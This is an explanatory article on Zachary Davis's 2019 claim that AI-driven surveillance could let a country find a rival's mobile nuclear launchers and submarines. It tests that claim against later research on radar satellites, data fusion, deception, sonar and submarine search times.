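# Zachary S. Davis on AI, sensing and the vulnerability of nuclear forces

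## What does Davis argue about AI and hidden nuclear forces?

In 2019 Zachary S. Davis, an American specialist in nuclear policy, argued that artificial intelligence could help one country find another's hidden nuclear weapons. He meant mainly mobile launchers, the vehicles that carry and fire ballistic missiles and stay safe by moving around, but he allowed that submarines might one day become easier to find too. A government that thinks a rival can find its hidden weapons can no longer count on being able to retaliate. The prospect of retaliation is most of what stops nuclear powers from attacking each other, so Davis thought this belief could do damage even if it was false.

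Davis is a senior fellow at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, one of the US laboratories that design nuclear weapons, and a research professor at the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, where he teaches courses on countering the spread of such weapons. His biography from Livermore's Center for Global Security Research says he began his career at the Congressional Research Service, later served with the State Department and the National Security Council, and in 2007 was senior adviser at the National Counterproliferation Center, part of the office that oversees US intelligence. His doctorate is in international relations, and his interests reflect that training. He is more interested in what would happen if machines became good at finding launchers than in how good they are likely to get.

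### Why some nuclear forces hide

A second strike is nuclear retaliation by forces that have survived an enemy's first attack. An attack on a country's nuclear forces, as opposed to its cities, is a counterforce strike, and strategists call it disarming if it leaves the victim too little to retaliate with. A nuclear arsenal's value as a deterrent therefore depends more on how many weapons would survive a first attack than on how many the country owns.

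Nuclear forces can survive an attack through hardening or hiding. A missile silo stays in one place, and rivals know where it is from satellite photographs, so its builders rely on hardening. They use enough concrete and steel that only a very close nuclear explosion will destroy the missile inside. An attacker then needs at least one accurate warhead for every silo, and usually more. A mobile launcher has no such protection. A nuclear blast a few kilometres away can wreck it, and so can a direct hit from a conventional missile, so it survives only if the attacker does not know where it is when the weapons arrive. The same is true of an SSBN, a nuclear-powered submarine that carries nuclear ballistic missiles, although the ocean gives it a larger area to hide in.

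When two rivals both have forces that can survive in one of these ways, neither can attack without expecting devastating retaliation. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) dates this condition, mutual assured destruction, to the late 1950s. Davis also calls it mutual vulnerability, because it depends on each side remaining exposed to the other. Gasser, Loss and Reddie's *Assessing the Strategic Effects of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a summary of a workshop at Livermore, gives a Cold War definition of the related idea of strategic stability. A relationship was stable if neither side felt pressure to strike first with nuclear weapons, and neither expected the other to gain a first-strike advantage by modernising its forces. Finding the hidden forces would undermine both conditions.

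### The chain from sensor to disarming strike

Davis (2019) makes the argument in several short passages of *Artificial Intelligence on the Battlefield*, a report Livermore published in March of that year. When put in order, the passages build on one another.

Davis starts from the problem that armed forces collect far more data about their adversaries' forces than analysts can look at. Collecting and interpreting this information is called intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR). By AI, Davis mostly means pattern-recognition software, specifically neural networks that learn from examples to identify a given kind of object. He writes that such software is very good at searching large collections "as long as you know what you are looking for". Its natural first use is to find missiles and troops in satellite and drone images. Davis points to the National Geospatial-Intelligence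 Agency, which analyses satellite imagery for the US government, and to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme whose first task was to help locate Islamic State fighters.

Recognising a launcher in one photograph is of limited use, because the launcher can drive away. Data fusion helps by combining reports from different sensors and sources into one estimate of what is where. A radar satellite might detect a large vehicle, an intercepted radio message might suggest which unit it belongs to, and a drone might follow it down the road. Davis takes his examples of mixed sources from his old field. Researchers at Livermore used neural networks to search text, images and video together for signs of weapons programmes, and machine learning made it possible to combine trade and financial records with secret intelligence to expose smuggling networks. Under the heading "A System of Systems Enabling Exquisite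 ISR", Davis imagines something similar on the scale of a war, across land, sea, air, space and computer networks. An attacker with such a system could locate, track and target "strategic assets" (Davis lists aircraft carriers, mobile missiles and nuclear weapons).

The next requirement is a weapon that arrives before the target moves. Fast processing lets a force strike quickly and from far away. Davis cites a 2018 study by the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, and reports that systems linking intelligence and command are well suited to finding and targeting missile batteries in the field. These batteries are part of the Russian and Chinese defences meant to keep US forces at a distance, so the study concerns conventional war, and Davis himself extends the finding to nuclear forces. Gasser and colleagues report from the workshop that a country with good enough sensors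 might manage a disarming strike, or seem able to, without using nuclear weapons. A government might find such an attack less unthinkable.

Some of the enemy's missiles would probably survive the strike and be launched. Davis therefore adds missile defence, which AI could improve by helping to detect incoming missiles, track them and tell real warheads from decoys. If the strike destroyed "a significant portion" of the enemy's forces and the defences shot down the rest, a disarming strike would begin to look possible.

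The argument needs every one of these links, and a little arithmetic shows how demanding that is. Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers with one warhead each. An attacker locates 90% of them, still knows where 90% of those are when its weapons arrive, and destroys 90% of what it aims at. Multiply the three figures and about 73 launchers are gone, which leaves 27. A missile defence that stops four warheads in five would let through about five, and five warheads can destroy five cities. If the attacker finds only half of the launchers to begin with, about 60 survive and 12 warheads get through. These are made-up figures, as Davis gives none. (He does mention a 90% success rate elsewhere in the report, as an example of one that could mislead decision makers.)

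Missile defence would have to stop the missiles that survive an attack on their launchers. It might cope with a handful of warheads even if it could not stop hundreds, so it becomes more useful as the attacker gets better at finding and hitting launchers. If the search misses too many launchers, more warheads will remain than the defence can stop.

Davis leaves mostly implicit that the chain has to hold separately for each kind of hidden force a country has. A country with missile submarines at sea can still retaliate after losing every launcher on land, and success against trucks in a forest does not carry over to submarines in deep water. If the argument is right, a country that depends on mobile missiles alone would be much more vulnerable than Russia or the United States.

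### How firmly Davis puts it

Davis is more confident about finding hidden forces on land than at sea. In discussing deterrence, he writes that effective defences combined with ISR "that makes it possible to locate mobile targets" revive old fears of a surprise first strike. He also names mobile missiles among the things an attacker might target. But he mostly describes what such surveillance would make possible, and does not predict that a given country will be able to track a given share of a rival's launchers by a given date.

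The claim about submarines is weaker. It comes last in a list of eight possible surprises, which also includes polluted data and cyberattacks on nuclear command systems, and it begins "If it were eventually possible". Davis attributes the possible breakthrough to "a variety of AI-supported information gathering methods, emerging technologies, and analytic tools", which could mean almost anything, and names no sensor or search method. The report mentions undersea craft earlier, but only as vehicles that will benefit from better navigation software. But the stakes are highest here. Davis writes that tracking submarines could bring "the sanctity of assured retaliation" into question and push governments towards firing on warning of an attack.

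Other writers make stronger claims than Davis. James Johnson, in a passage that appears in the Arms Control Association's *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, writes that AI and big-data analysis "can dramatically improve" the ability of armed forces to find and destroy a rival's nuclear deterrent, and he names submarines and mobile missiles together. Readers who come to Davis through such work may remember his claim as stronger than it is.

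Davis is cautious partly because the paper is an early overview. Its subtitle begins "An Initial Survey", and Davis explains in the introduction that it should set an agenda and raise large questions without going deeply into any of them. Perhaps two of its seventeen pages deal with hidden forces, and they neither model detection nor estimate the probability of a successful strike. They don't discuss how much ground a sensor covers, how often it looks, how many false alarms it raises or how long a launcher stays put. Davis comes closest to a forecast in writing that widespread AI-supported surveillance would probably affect regional stability in Asia and Europe within five to ten years, between 2024 and 2029. That passage is chiefly about the conventional balance between the United States and its allies on one side and Russia and China on the other.

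Davis had spent years studying what he and his colleagues call strategic latency. The Center for Global Security Research describes this as a technology's potential to shift the balance of power, which may go unused or even unnoticed until other conditions are met. Davis describes AI as full of latent military potential. Someone looking for latency will collect possibilities, including remote ones, and the submarine item seems to be one of these. Collecting possibilities is a reasonable way to decide what deserves study, but it doesn't establish how worried anyone should be.

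### The report and the article

Davis published a second version, *Artificial Intelligence on the Battlefield*, later in 2019 in PRISM, a journal of the US National Defense University. Much of it matches the Livermore report word for word, but some edits change the emphasis.

In the article, Davis ranks surprise attack first among the uses of AI that might affect deterrence. The report already put it "first and most fundamentally" among AI's effects on deterrence, so the bigger change is in the arrangement. The report discusses mutual vulnerability five pages before surprise attack, among the general drawbacks of new technology. The article discusses it directly after surprise attack, under the heading "Farewell to Mutual Vulnerability?", so readers see the two halves of the argument together. Davis also adds that AI able to locate and target strategic assets could alter the logic of deterrence.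 He keeps the statement that this logic is fundamentally unchanged, which fits rather awkwardly with the addition.

The article omits several of the report's qualifications. "Initial Survey" is gone from the subtitle, as is the remark about setting an agenda. The article also leaves out an assurance from the report's last paragraph that advances in AI would not undermine recent changes in the US deterrence posture, "at least in the near term", which came with a reference to the Pentagon's 2018 review of nuclear policy. Davis does not explain this cut, which may have been made for space. The article should not be read as a change of mind, because it keeps the conditional wording about submarines and the long passages on bad data and on the difficulty of making separate military systems work together. The report remains the better source for Davis's view of the short term.

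Citations of Davis's *Artificial Intelligence on the Battlefield* (2019) vary because the PDF is headed volume 8, number 2, while the journal's web page, dated 4 October, gives volume 8, number 3. According to an author's note in both places, the article derives from a report of 13 February 2019, "AI and the Military: Forever Altering Strategic Stability".

### What Davis drew on

The most direct source was the workshop that Livermore held with the non-governmental group Technology for Global Security on 20 and 21 September 2018. According to Loss (2018), in *Annotated Bibliography for Workshop*, participants considered whether the practice of nuclear deterrence would need rethinking by the end of the next decade. The discussion already included the sequence that Davis published six months later, from AI-aided surveillance to a disarming strike to missile defences that stop the remaining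 weapons, but it also included a good deal of doubt. Gasser and colleagues concede that "direct evidence is in short supply" and report that some participants thought the security consequences of AI were exaggerated. They call the actual ability to carry out a disarming first strike "premature", but warn that the mere perception that an adversary was considering one could be destabilising.

The more general idea is older than the workshop. In "The New Era of Counterforce" (2017), Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that technology was making nuclear forces less survivable in two ways. Better accuracy undermines hardening, and better sensing undermines concealment. By a standard rule of thumb, halving a warhead's average miss distance helps against a silo about as much as making the explosion eight times larger. Their thesis does not depend on AI. Davis adds the proposal that AI will go through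 the data that the better sensors produce.

Davis cites Lieber and Press when considering what would happen if governments stopped accepting mutual vulnerability and tried to improve their odds in a first strike. For the possibility of a disarming strike, he cites "How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?", a 2018 study by Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Both works appear only in the endnotes, and Davis does not discuss their reasoning or use their figures. For the phrase "find, fix, and finish", which is central to the passage on targeting, he cites a Wired magazine article about using AI to look for missile sites in China. This is thin support for a claim about the survival of nuclear arsenals, though fairly normal for a survey.

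Davis has kept writing about technology and war, but mostly about other parts of it. Davis's *Strategic Latency Unleashed* (2021) is a collection about special operations forces. John Friberg, a retired US Army special forces warrant officer, lists its six sections in a notice of the book, and none is about the survival of nuclear forces. Davis's *Above Scorched Skies* (2024) is a novel about a war that spreads into space. Its prologue includes surveillance and strategic deterrence among the things that depend on satellites. No later statement by Davis on finding hidden launchers or submarines has come to light, so the view described here dates from 2019. Other writers have raised the same concern since then. When Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) set out the nuclear dangers of commercial innovation for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group in Washington, they listed new vulnerabilities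 of nuclear forces first.

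## Could AI find mobile missiles?

To destroy a mobile launcher, an attacker has to detect a vehicle, recognise it as a launcher, keep track of it, and pass its position to a weapon that arrives before the launcher moves away. AI helps most with recognition, and it can combine reports from many sensors. It helps much less when no sensor is pointing at the right stretch of road. Gaps in sensor coverage and deception are still serious obstacles against a large country whose crews are trying to hide.

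Even a short gap in tracking matters, although launchers are slow. Suppose an attacker loses sight of a launcher that can drive at up to 40 km/h. After 15 minutes it could be anywhere within 10 km of where it was last seen, a circle of about 314 square km. After an hour the circle covers about 5,027 square km, because the area grows with the square of the time. This ignores roads and terrain, which would rule out much of the circle. The circle also keeps growing while the attacker's weapon is in flight. If a nuclear warhead wrecks any launcher within 5 km, a figure chosen only for illustration, the attacker needs at least four warheads to cover the circle for this one launcher after 15 minutes and at least 64 after an hour.

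*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) discusses an optimistic scenario in which satellites pass over the roads every 24 minutes and long-range drones and other aircraft help fill the gaps. Between two passes, a launcher could reach any point in an area of about 800 square km, so the attacker would depend heavily on the aircraft. The paper's main objection is that although following one launcher would show that the method works, a disarming strike requires following nearly all of them at once.

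### Picking launchers out of the traffic

Recognition is difficult partly because launchers are rare. In a hypothetical country with a million vehicles, 100 are launchers. Each of the attacker's sensors detects 90% of the launchers and wrongly flags 1% of the other vehicles. One sensor used alone would detect 90 launchers but also produce about 10,000 false alarms. Data fusion improves the results greatly, by an amount that depends on how much agreement between sensors the attacker requires.

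| Rule for counting a vehicle as a launcher | Launchers found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor flags it | 90 | about 10,000 |
| Two sensors both flag it | 81 | about 100 |
| Three sensors all flag it | about 73 | about 1 |
| Any two of three sensors flag it | about 97 | about 300 |

Requiring all three sensors to agree removes almost every false alarm but misses 27 launchers. The looser rule in the last row misses only three. An attacker with plenty of weapons might prefer the looser rule and also hit the 300 vehicles it wrongly flags.

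The table assumes that the sensors make their mistakes independently, but a competent defender will try to make them fail together. A launcher inside a tunnel appears in neither the photograph nor the radar image. Decoys can also fool several sensors at once. If the defender adds 500 decoys that pass each sensor's test as often as a real launcher does, about 365 of them will pass all three, and the attacker will have five false targets for every real one.

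### The evidence Davis cited

The Wired article that Davis cites for "find, fix, and finish" describes an experiment with impressive results. In *Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites*, Marcum, Curt Davis of the University of Missouri, and colleagues (2017) trained neural networks to recognise air-defence sites in satellite images. Although they had fewer than 100 Chinese examples to train on, the best network averaged 98.2% accuracy on the Chinese data. They then used it to search about 90,000 square km of south-eastern China, divided into about 19.6 million small image tiles. The network flagged about 9,300 tiles, which other software grouped into about 2,100 candidate sites for people to check.

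The checking took about 42 minutes, compared with 60 hours for a search by eye. According to beSpacific's *AI Can Help Hunt Down Missile Sites in China*, which reposts part of the Wired article, the system matched the 90% accuracy of expert analysts and worked even for people with no experience of reading such images. A follow-up paper, *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites Using Spatial Fusion* (2020), lists 16 known sites in the area, two of which the earlier search had discovered. The software had therefore given its human reviewers more than a hundred false candidates for every real site, so although it filtered the images very well, people still had to identify the sites.

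All of this work concerned fixed sites. An air-defence site has a recognisable layout and stays in place for years, so the researchers could use old pictures and take as long as they liked. A mobile launcher could drive 28 km in those 42 minutes. The follow-up paper came a little closer to the problem of finding mobile missiles by training separate detectors for launch pads, missiles and launch vehicles and combining the results by location. But the detectors all worked on satellite photographs, so a single cloud or camouflage net could defeat all of them at once. TWZ's *China Building SAM Sites That Allow Missiles To Be Fired From Within* reports, with satellite images from September 2025, that China has since begun building air-defence sites where missiles can fire from inside bunkers. These sites are easy to see in photographs, but their roofs make it harder to tell whether a launcher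 is inside.

Davis's other piece of evidence is the Defense Science Board's *Study on Countering Anti-access Systems with Longer Range and Standoff Capabilities* (2018), known as Assault Breaker II. Davis says the study "demonstrated" its conclusion about missile batteries. Inside Defense described Assault Breaker II as a classified concept of operations (a plan for how forces would fight) and reported that the board made nine classified recommendations. "Demonstrated" is a strong word for a plan, and because the plan is classified, outsiders cannot check how often the system would find its targets.

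Doubleday (2019), in *DARPA advancing 'Assault Breaker II' to test technologies underpinning multi-domain operations*, reported that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was taking the idea forward by the following spring. DARPA's model was a 1970s project for stopping a Soviet invasion of Western Europe with conventional weapons. But an invading army has to advance along roads its opponent is watching, while a nuclear launcher can park deep inside its own country.

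### Radar from space

Satellite cameras need daylight and fairly clear skies. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, estimate that both conditions hold over land about 30% of the time. In a year of weather records for two American submarine bases and two bomber bases, they found that a satellite could have photographed all four at once in less than 1% of the hours.

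Radar works at night and through cloud, so a serious search from space has to rely on it. Synthetic aperture radar uses the satellite's own motion to imitate a very large antenna and produces a detailed image of the ground. Moving-target radar detects vehicles by the slight shift their movement causes in the echo's frequency. This is hard to do from orbit, because the satellite's own speed causes a far larger shift than a truck does. A parked launcher causes no shift of its own, so it disappears from the moving-target display and the attacker has to find it again in the images.

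In 2007 the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of policies for the US Congress, examined designs for a military system of this kind. Fetter and Sankaran report that the most capable design had 21 satellites and would have cost $33–46 billion to design and build, and about the same amount to operate for 20 years. On the most optimistic assumptions, it would have observed fairly fast-moving targets 40–67% of the time, so a launcher would have been out of view at least a third of the time.

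Radar satellites have become much cheaper since then. The Finnish company ICEYE builds them for $5–10 million each, and they can show details as small as 25 cm. But each covers only about a hundredth of the area per orbit that one of the 2007 designs would have covered. An attacker would need about a hundred of them, costing $0.5–1 billion in total, to match one large satellite priced at around $1 billion. By this rough measure, the price of radar coverage has fallen much less than the price of a radar satellite. A hundred small satellites can also look at a place more often than one large one can, and launches now cost far less. Fetter and Sankaran think that hundreds or thousands of small satellites could watch the Earth's surface persistently.

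The most direct work on whether such a system could hold mobile missiles at risk is by Thomas MacDonald, a nuclear policy researcher. In *Hide and Seek*, a 2021 doctoral thesis, MacDonald simulated constellations of radar satellites, estimated how often they would detect launchers, and modelled attacks on a major nuclear power and on a weaker one. Tracking required 50 or more satellites, depending on conditions, and a few hundred billion dollars. MacDonald also found that cheap or already available countermeasures would defeat the tracking, and concluded that radar satellites were unlikely to make mobile missiles vulnerable. *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* (MacDonald 2023) argues that other scholars underestimate the difficulty because they implicitly assume that crews operate their launchers badly. According to MacDonald, simple changes in how crews operate are enough to keep the missiles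 safe today.

Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, doubted that a proposed American space radar could keep following China's DF-31 missiles if China took countermeasures. But Li also concluded that the missiles' survival was not guaranteed, given the size of the US arsenal. An attacker with enough warheads can destroy a launcher without knowing exactly where it is.

The United States will not launch the first satellite of its planned radar constellation until 2028, according to the AI policy researcher Govind Pimpale in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026). As of late 2026, the case for tracking every launcher from space depends on satellites that are not yet in orbit. The Cipher Brief's *The Future of Intelligence Space Assets SAR Electro Optical and AI Fusion* describes radar, cameras and AI together as already able to "provide constant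 almost real-time global surveillance", which is fair only as a description of the goal.

### Project Maven and the software in use

The software that analyzes the images is much further along. Project Maven started in 2017 with drone video from Iraq and Syria, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency took over most of it in 2023. Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at MIT, writes in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) that machine learning now helps with much of the agency's initial processing of satellite images, because there are too many for people to handle alone. Much US targeting, nuclear and conventional, is based on those images, so AI is already part of how the United States picks nuclear targets, although people still work alongside it.

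Maven is better evidence about analysing images than about collecting them. Its drones could circle for hours over fighters who had little means of shooting them down. Better software for analysing images would not get drones past the air defences of Russia and China, which are among the best in the world. Fetter and Sankaran point out that surveillance aircraft cannot fly over an adversary's territory in peacetime and are vulnerable there in war.

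Some military writers think existing surveillance threatens mobile launchers. Wermeling (2026), in *Countering Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance in the Pacific*, treats it as an open question whether the US Army's and Marine Corps' mobile launchers would survive against China. These conventional launchers would operate in the Pacific, within reach of Chinese forces, so their crews would have a harder time hiding than the crew of a nuclear missile deep inside Russia or China.

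### The case that the hunt is becoming practical

Paul Bracken, an American strategist, argues in *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2020) that the focus on satellites is too narrow. He thinks no single sensor will be enough to find mobile missiles, but many together might be. His list includes drone video, intercepted messages, phone tracking, hacked security cameras, spies and new kinds of radar. Each gives the attacker another brief contact with the target, which Bracken calls a touchpoint. AI would decide where to direct the sensors, work out the launcher's position from what they collect, and send it to a fast weapon such as a hypersonic missile.

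This is a better argument than one that relies on a larger constellation. In the fusion example, the attacker gained so much because the sensors failed independently, and a hacked phone and a radar satellite fail for different reasons. A net over a launcher doesn't stop an attacker from tracking a guard's phone. Bracken also suggests tracking the people around the missiles, including crews, guards and senior officers, and using their habits to predict where a launcher will go next and where it will go after that. A good prediction would shrink the search circle before any sensor scanned it.

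But Bracken's report is an argument about where technology is heading, and it gives no measured rate of success. Bracken says the programmes are highly secret. He also says no country has ever fully dispersed its mobile missiles from their peacetime locations, so prediction software would have to learn from routine exercises and then forecast what crews would do in a crisis unlike anything in its data.

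Pimpale's essay, published by AI Frontiers in June 2026, makes a simpler case. It argues that launchers are easy to destroy once found, that enough radar satellites could find them, and that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten. That would reduce MacDonald's few hundred billion dollars to a few tens of billions, which the United States could afford. But lower costs would not deal with MacDonald's countermeasures. The essay has only a few sentences on locating launchers and does not mention decoys or camouflage. It argues that a country with weaker AI would struggle to build countermeasures quickly, but some of the best ones need no AI.

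In the 1980s, the Soviet Union worked on a mobile intercontinental missile whose launcher looked like an ordinary articulated lorry. Fetter and Sankaran write that even with the sharpest satellite images, no one could have told it from the hundreds of thousands of real lorries on Soviet roads. Making launchers look like common vehicles can work better than building decoys that look like launchers, because every similar vehicle in the country then serves as a decoy.

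### Davis's doubts, and Geist's

Davis worried about most of these problems himself. In the 2019 report, he warned that AI systems depend on data that may be wrong, out of date or deliberately corrupted, and that image-recognition software has trouble telling similar objects apart even when an enemy uses no camouflage or decoys. He also wrote that the US armed forces had no "master mechanism" for connecting their many AI systems, which different agencies and contractors had built for different purposes.

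Later developments have weakened the worry about integration more than the others. Long's account shows that machine learning is now an established part of turning satellite data into target lists, and in 2025 NATO bought its own version of the Maven software, which combines data from many sources in one system. Still, sharing a picture of a battlefield is very different from finding, tracking and hitting hundreds of launchers within minutes of each other, which nobody has publicly demonstrated.

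Davis's warning that a 90% success rate could mislead decision makers looks better now than it did in 2019. Fetter and Sankaran describe an experimental US Air Force target recognition program that had been trained on data from a sensor viewing a single missile at a slant. When testers gave it data from a sensor looking almost straight down at several missiles, it was right about 25% of the time but reported 90% confidence. A commander would be in far more danger from such a system than from the one Davis imagined, which really was right 90% of the time.

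Recognition software has improved much since that test, but retraining a program requires examples of what it got wrong. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American Patriot missile defence system failed against Iraqi missiles that broke up in flight and confused its tracking software. Engineers made eleven software changes before it worked, and they had time because the war lasted weeks. An attacker attempting a disarming nuclear strike gets only one try, and the defender may have kept its best tricks out of every peacetime exercise.

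Edward Geist, co-author of the RAND study that Davis cited, has developed the point about deception into a general theory. Herbert Lin's review of Geist's book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) for the Arms Control Association offers two reasons why more data will not give an attacker a complete view. First, some of the data will be false, and the attacker cannot derive a theory of which reports to ignore from the data alone. Second, many different arrangements of forces could produce the same sensor readings, and the work of sorting through them can outgrow any computer's ability to finish in time.

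The computational argument is the weaker of the two. As Lin concedes, it applies to the worst cases, and an approximate answer is often far easier to compute and may be enough for an attacker with spare warheads. Deception is harder to overcome, because the defender knows where the launchers are and can test tricks against a simulated attack, while the attacker has to guess the tricks. Geist therefore expects AI to be most useful to the side that hides. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* sums up this idea with Geist's phrase, a "fog of war machine".

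Writers on both sides of the debate describe how AI could help a defender deceive an attacker. Fetter and Sankaran think a defender could cheaply deploy hundreds of decoy transmitters for every real one, with AI generating signals that are hard to tell from authentic ones. Bracken expects the hunt for mobile missiles to succeed more often than Geist does, but he also predicts that AI-made images, voices and intercepts will mislead attackers about where a missile force is.

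However, deception only helps countries that practise it. Bracken thinks Pakistan and North Korea have been slow to recognise the threat to their small forces. A country with a few dozen launchers, a limited road network and crews who follow the same routine every month could lose most of its launchers to methods that would fail against Russia.

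## Could AI find submarines?

A satellite can photograph a mobile launcher in the open under a clear sky, but not a submarine in deep water, because seawater absorbs nearly all light within about 200 metres of the surface and absorbs radar and most radio waves much sooner. Sound travels farther, so navies search for submarines mainly by listening. In deep water, a layer that traps sound can carry a submarine's noise for hundreds of miles. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale's essay on disarming attacks, describes how the US Navy laid microphones on the seabed between Greenland, Iceland and Britain during the Cold War.

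Passive sonar only listens, so it does not reveal the listener. It usually gives the direction of a noise but not its distance, and it is useless against a submarine quieter than the sea around it. Active sonar sends out a pulse of sound and listens for the echo, so it works even on a silent submarine. But the echo has to travel all the way back to the hunter, while the submarine's crew only need to hear the pulse arrive, so they can detect the hunter from much farther away than the hunter can detect them, and move off.

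Submarines have become so quiet that they sometimes run into each other, as a British and a French missile submarine did in the Atlantic in 2009. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, cites a Chinese navy study of how far away US equipment could hear a slow Chinese submarine in the Miyako Strait, a 250 km wide passage into the Pacific. The estimates were 5 to 63 km for a large array of microphones on the seabed and 1 to 6 km for one towed behind a ship. The ranges vary so much partly because sea conditions change. Background noise in the deep South China Sea, for example, can be 100 times stronger in one season than in another.

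### Missed submarines and false alarms

Sonar software tests whether each faint sound is more likely to be a submarine or noise. As in the search for launchers, a looser test misses fewer real targets but raises more false alarms.

Suppose a network of sensors runs a million tests an hour. If one test in 100,000 gives a false alarm, crews have 240 false contacts to investigate every day. A stricter threshold, with one false alarm in ten million tests, cuts this to two or three a day. But in a simple statistical model, the stricter threshold could also reduce the chance of detecting a faint submarine on a single test from 59% to 24%. If the submarine's signal were half as strong, even the looser threshold would catch it only 2% of the time. (These figures assume bell-curve noise and a submarine signal of 4.5 standard deviations.)

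AI can make a submarine's sound stand out more clearly from the noise, which reduces both missed submarines and false alarms. There is still a trade-off between the two, and quiet submarines give the software the least signal to analyze. According to Stefanick, published neural networks for sonar still perform worse as the signal weakens, and the most successful ones also use the physics of the ocean.

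Training data is another difficulty. Fitzsimmons (2026), in *A comprehensive examination of the current AI landscape in ocean sciences*, finds that machine learning is already useful for estimating conditions below the surface, which should help sonar operators predict how sound will travel. But observations of the deep ocean are sparse, and models often transfer poorly from one setting to another. A navy hunting submarines also needs recordings of its rival's newest boats, which the rival tries hard to prevent it from getting.

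### What other sensors could add

Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examines quantum sensors, AI, space-based sensors and advanced acoustics, and finds that only AI applied to passive sonar improves detection. Sanchez calls that improvement evolutionary and concludes that a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely to appear in the coming decades.

A submarine's steel hull slightly distorts the Earth's magnetic field, and a detector can pick this up from about 1 km away. The distortion weakens with the cube of the distance. Compared with its strength at 1 km, it is 216 times weaker at 6 km, the range some people claim for new quantum detectors, and 8,000 times weaker at 20 km. A detector sensitive enough to work at such distances would also be easy to fool with a magnetic decoy.

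Radar satellites can sometimes detect a submerged submarine, but only from the disturbance its wake makes at the surface. In Chinese simulations that Stefanick cites, the chance of detection fell sharply if the submarine was slow or deep, or if the wind was strong. Missile submarines on patrol are usually both slow and deep. Lidar, which measures reflections from a laser, can penetrate a little way into the water but not through cloud, which covers 50% to nearly 80% of the sky over the Taiwan Strait.

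### How long would a search take?

Stefanick also estimates how long attack submarines, which hunt ships and other submarines, would take to find missile submarines. In this example, five Russian or Chinese missile submarines are hiding in 3 million square km of sea. Each has its own patrol area, and the United States knows the boundaries. Ten American attack submarines search at 10 km/h, two in each area. They detect everything within 10 km and never have a false alarm, and nobody interferes with them.

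Each hunter sweeps a strip 20 km wide, so two of them cover 400 square km an hour and need 63 days to search 600,000 square km. If the missile submarines stayed still, the hunters would find all five in that time. But a moving submarine can enter water the hunters have already searched, so the chance of having found all five after 60 days is only about 10%. It takes about 180 days to reach a 95% chance of finding each one, and even then the chance of having found all five is only 77%.

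These assumptions mostly favour the hunters, but the result depends heavily on the 10 km detection range, which better software might extend. If AI doubled the range, the chance of finding all five within 60 days would rise from about 10% to about 45%. That would be a big improvement, but still a poor basis for starting a nuclear war. To have a 95% chance of finding all five within a week, the hunters would need to search about 40 times as fast as in the original example.

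The hunters also have to keep following each submarine they find until they have found them all. Stefanick considers a relay of underwater drones, in which each drone follows a submarine until it runs low on energy and then hands over to another. If the drones can signal each other over only 10 km, one must be waiting roughly every 10 km across the patrol area. For 10 million square km of ocean, that means about 100,000 drones, plus more in transit and under repair. A longer-lasting battery would not reduce this number, which depends on how far the drones can communicate. Even 10 km is optimistic, because a signal loud enough to carry that far could alert the submarine.

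*AI below the waterline* (2026), a Brookings report by Bruce Jones and David Victor, also emphasises communication. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary, they argue that underwater physics sharply limits "kill webs", networks of connected devices for finding and attacking targets. One of the best arguments that mobile missiles are vulnerable is that an attacker can combine reports from many different sensors, and this limit weakens that argument for submarines. The most sensitive way of combining sensors underwater also needs the most communication, because each sensor has to send its raw data instead of a short report of a detection.

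Brookings' summary of the report says the laws of physics keep the seas far from transparent, but qualifies this with "for now". The report also isn't entirely independent support for Stefanick, because he is a fellow at Brookings and thanks Jones for ideas.

### Whose submarines are easier to find?

American missile submarines patrol alone across tens of millions of square km of the Atlantic and Pacific. They are probably the quietest nuclear submarines in the world, and their main protection is that an enemy has no practical way to begin looking. Stefanick estimates that searching their patrol areas would take about ten times as long as searching Russian or Chinese ones. In the example above, reaching a 95% chance of finding each submarine would take about five years.

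Russia and China keep their missile submarines closer to home, in defended waters called bastions. Russia's bastions are probably in the Barents and Kara Seas in the Arctic and the Sea of Okhotsk in the Pacific, while China's are thought to include the South China Sea and the Yellow Sea. This makes the search area much smaller, and US allies are near the bases and some of the exits. China's submarines have also been noisier than American ones, although they are getting quieter. But an American submarine that enters a bastion faces mines, patrol aircraft, decoys and seabed sensors.

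Stefanick expects that for the next 20 years and beyond, new technology will protect missile submarines more than it threatens them, because the defender works in its own waters. It can connect sensors to the shore by cable, recharge its drones nearby and use active sonar freely. Its AI can learn the local background noise from years of recordings. The attacker has to bring its equipment thousands of kilometres and keep it hidden.

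The defender searches for the hunter while the hunter searches for the missile submarine. If the defender is three times as likely as the hunter to succeed in any given hour, it has a 75% chance of succeeding first. Even if the hunter finds the missile submarine first and begins to follow it, the submarine can lead the hunter past a field of friendly sensors, which navies call delousing.

Bastions have failed before, however. In the 1980s the United States could follow Soviet missile submarines so well that David Jeremiah, a former commander of its Pacific Fleet, later recalled being able to threaten them at short notice "in almost any set of circumstances". It needed only quieter submarines than the Soviet Union had, not modern AI. By 2018 this advantage had shrunk so much that James Fanell, a retired US Navy intelligence officer, told Congress that the United States could not be highly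 certain of finding Chinese missile submarines once a crisis began. Submarines are hard to find today because navies spent decades making them quiet, and if a country falls behind in this, its submarines could again be followed.

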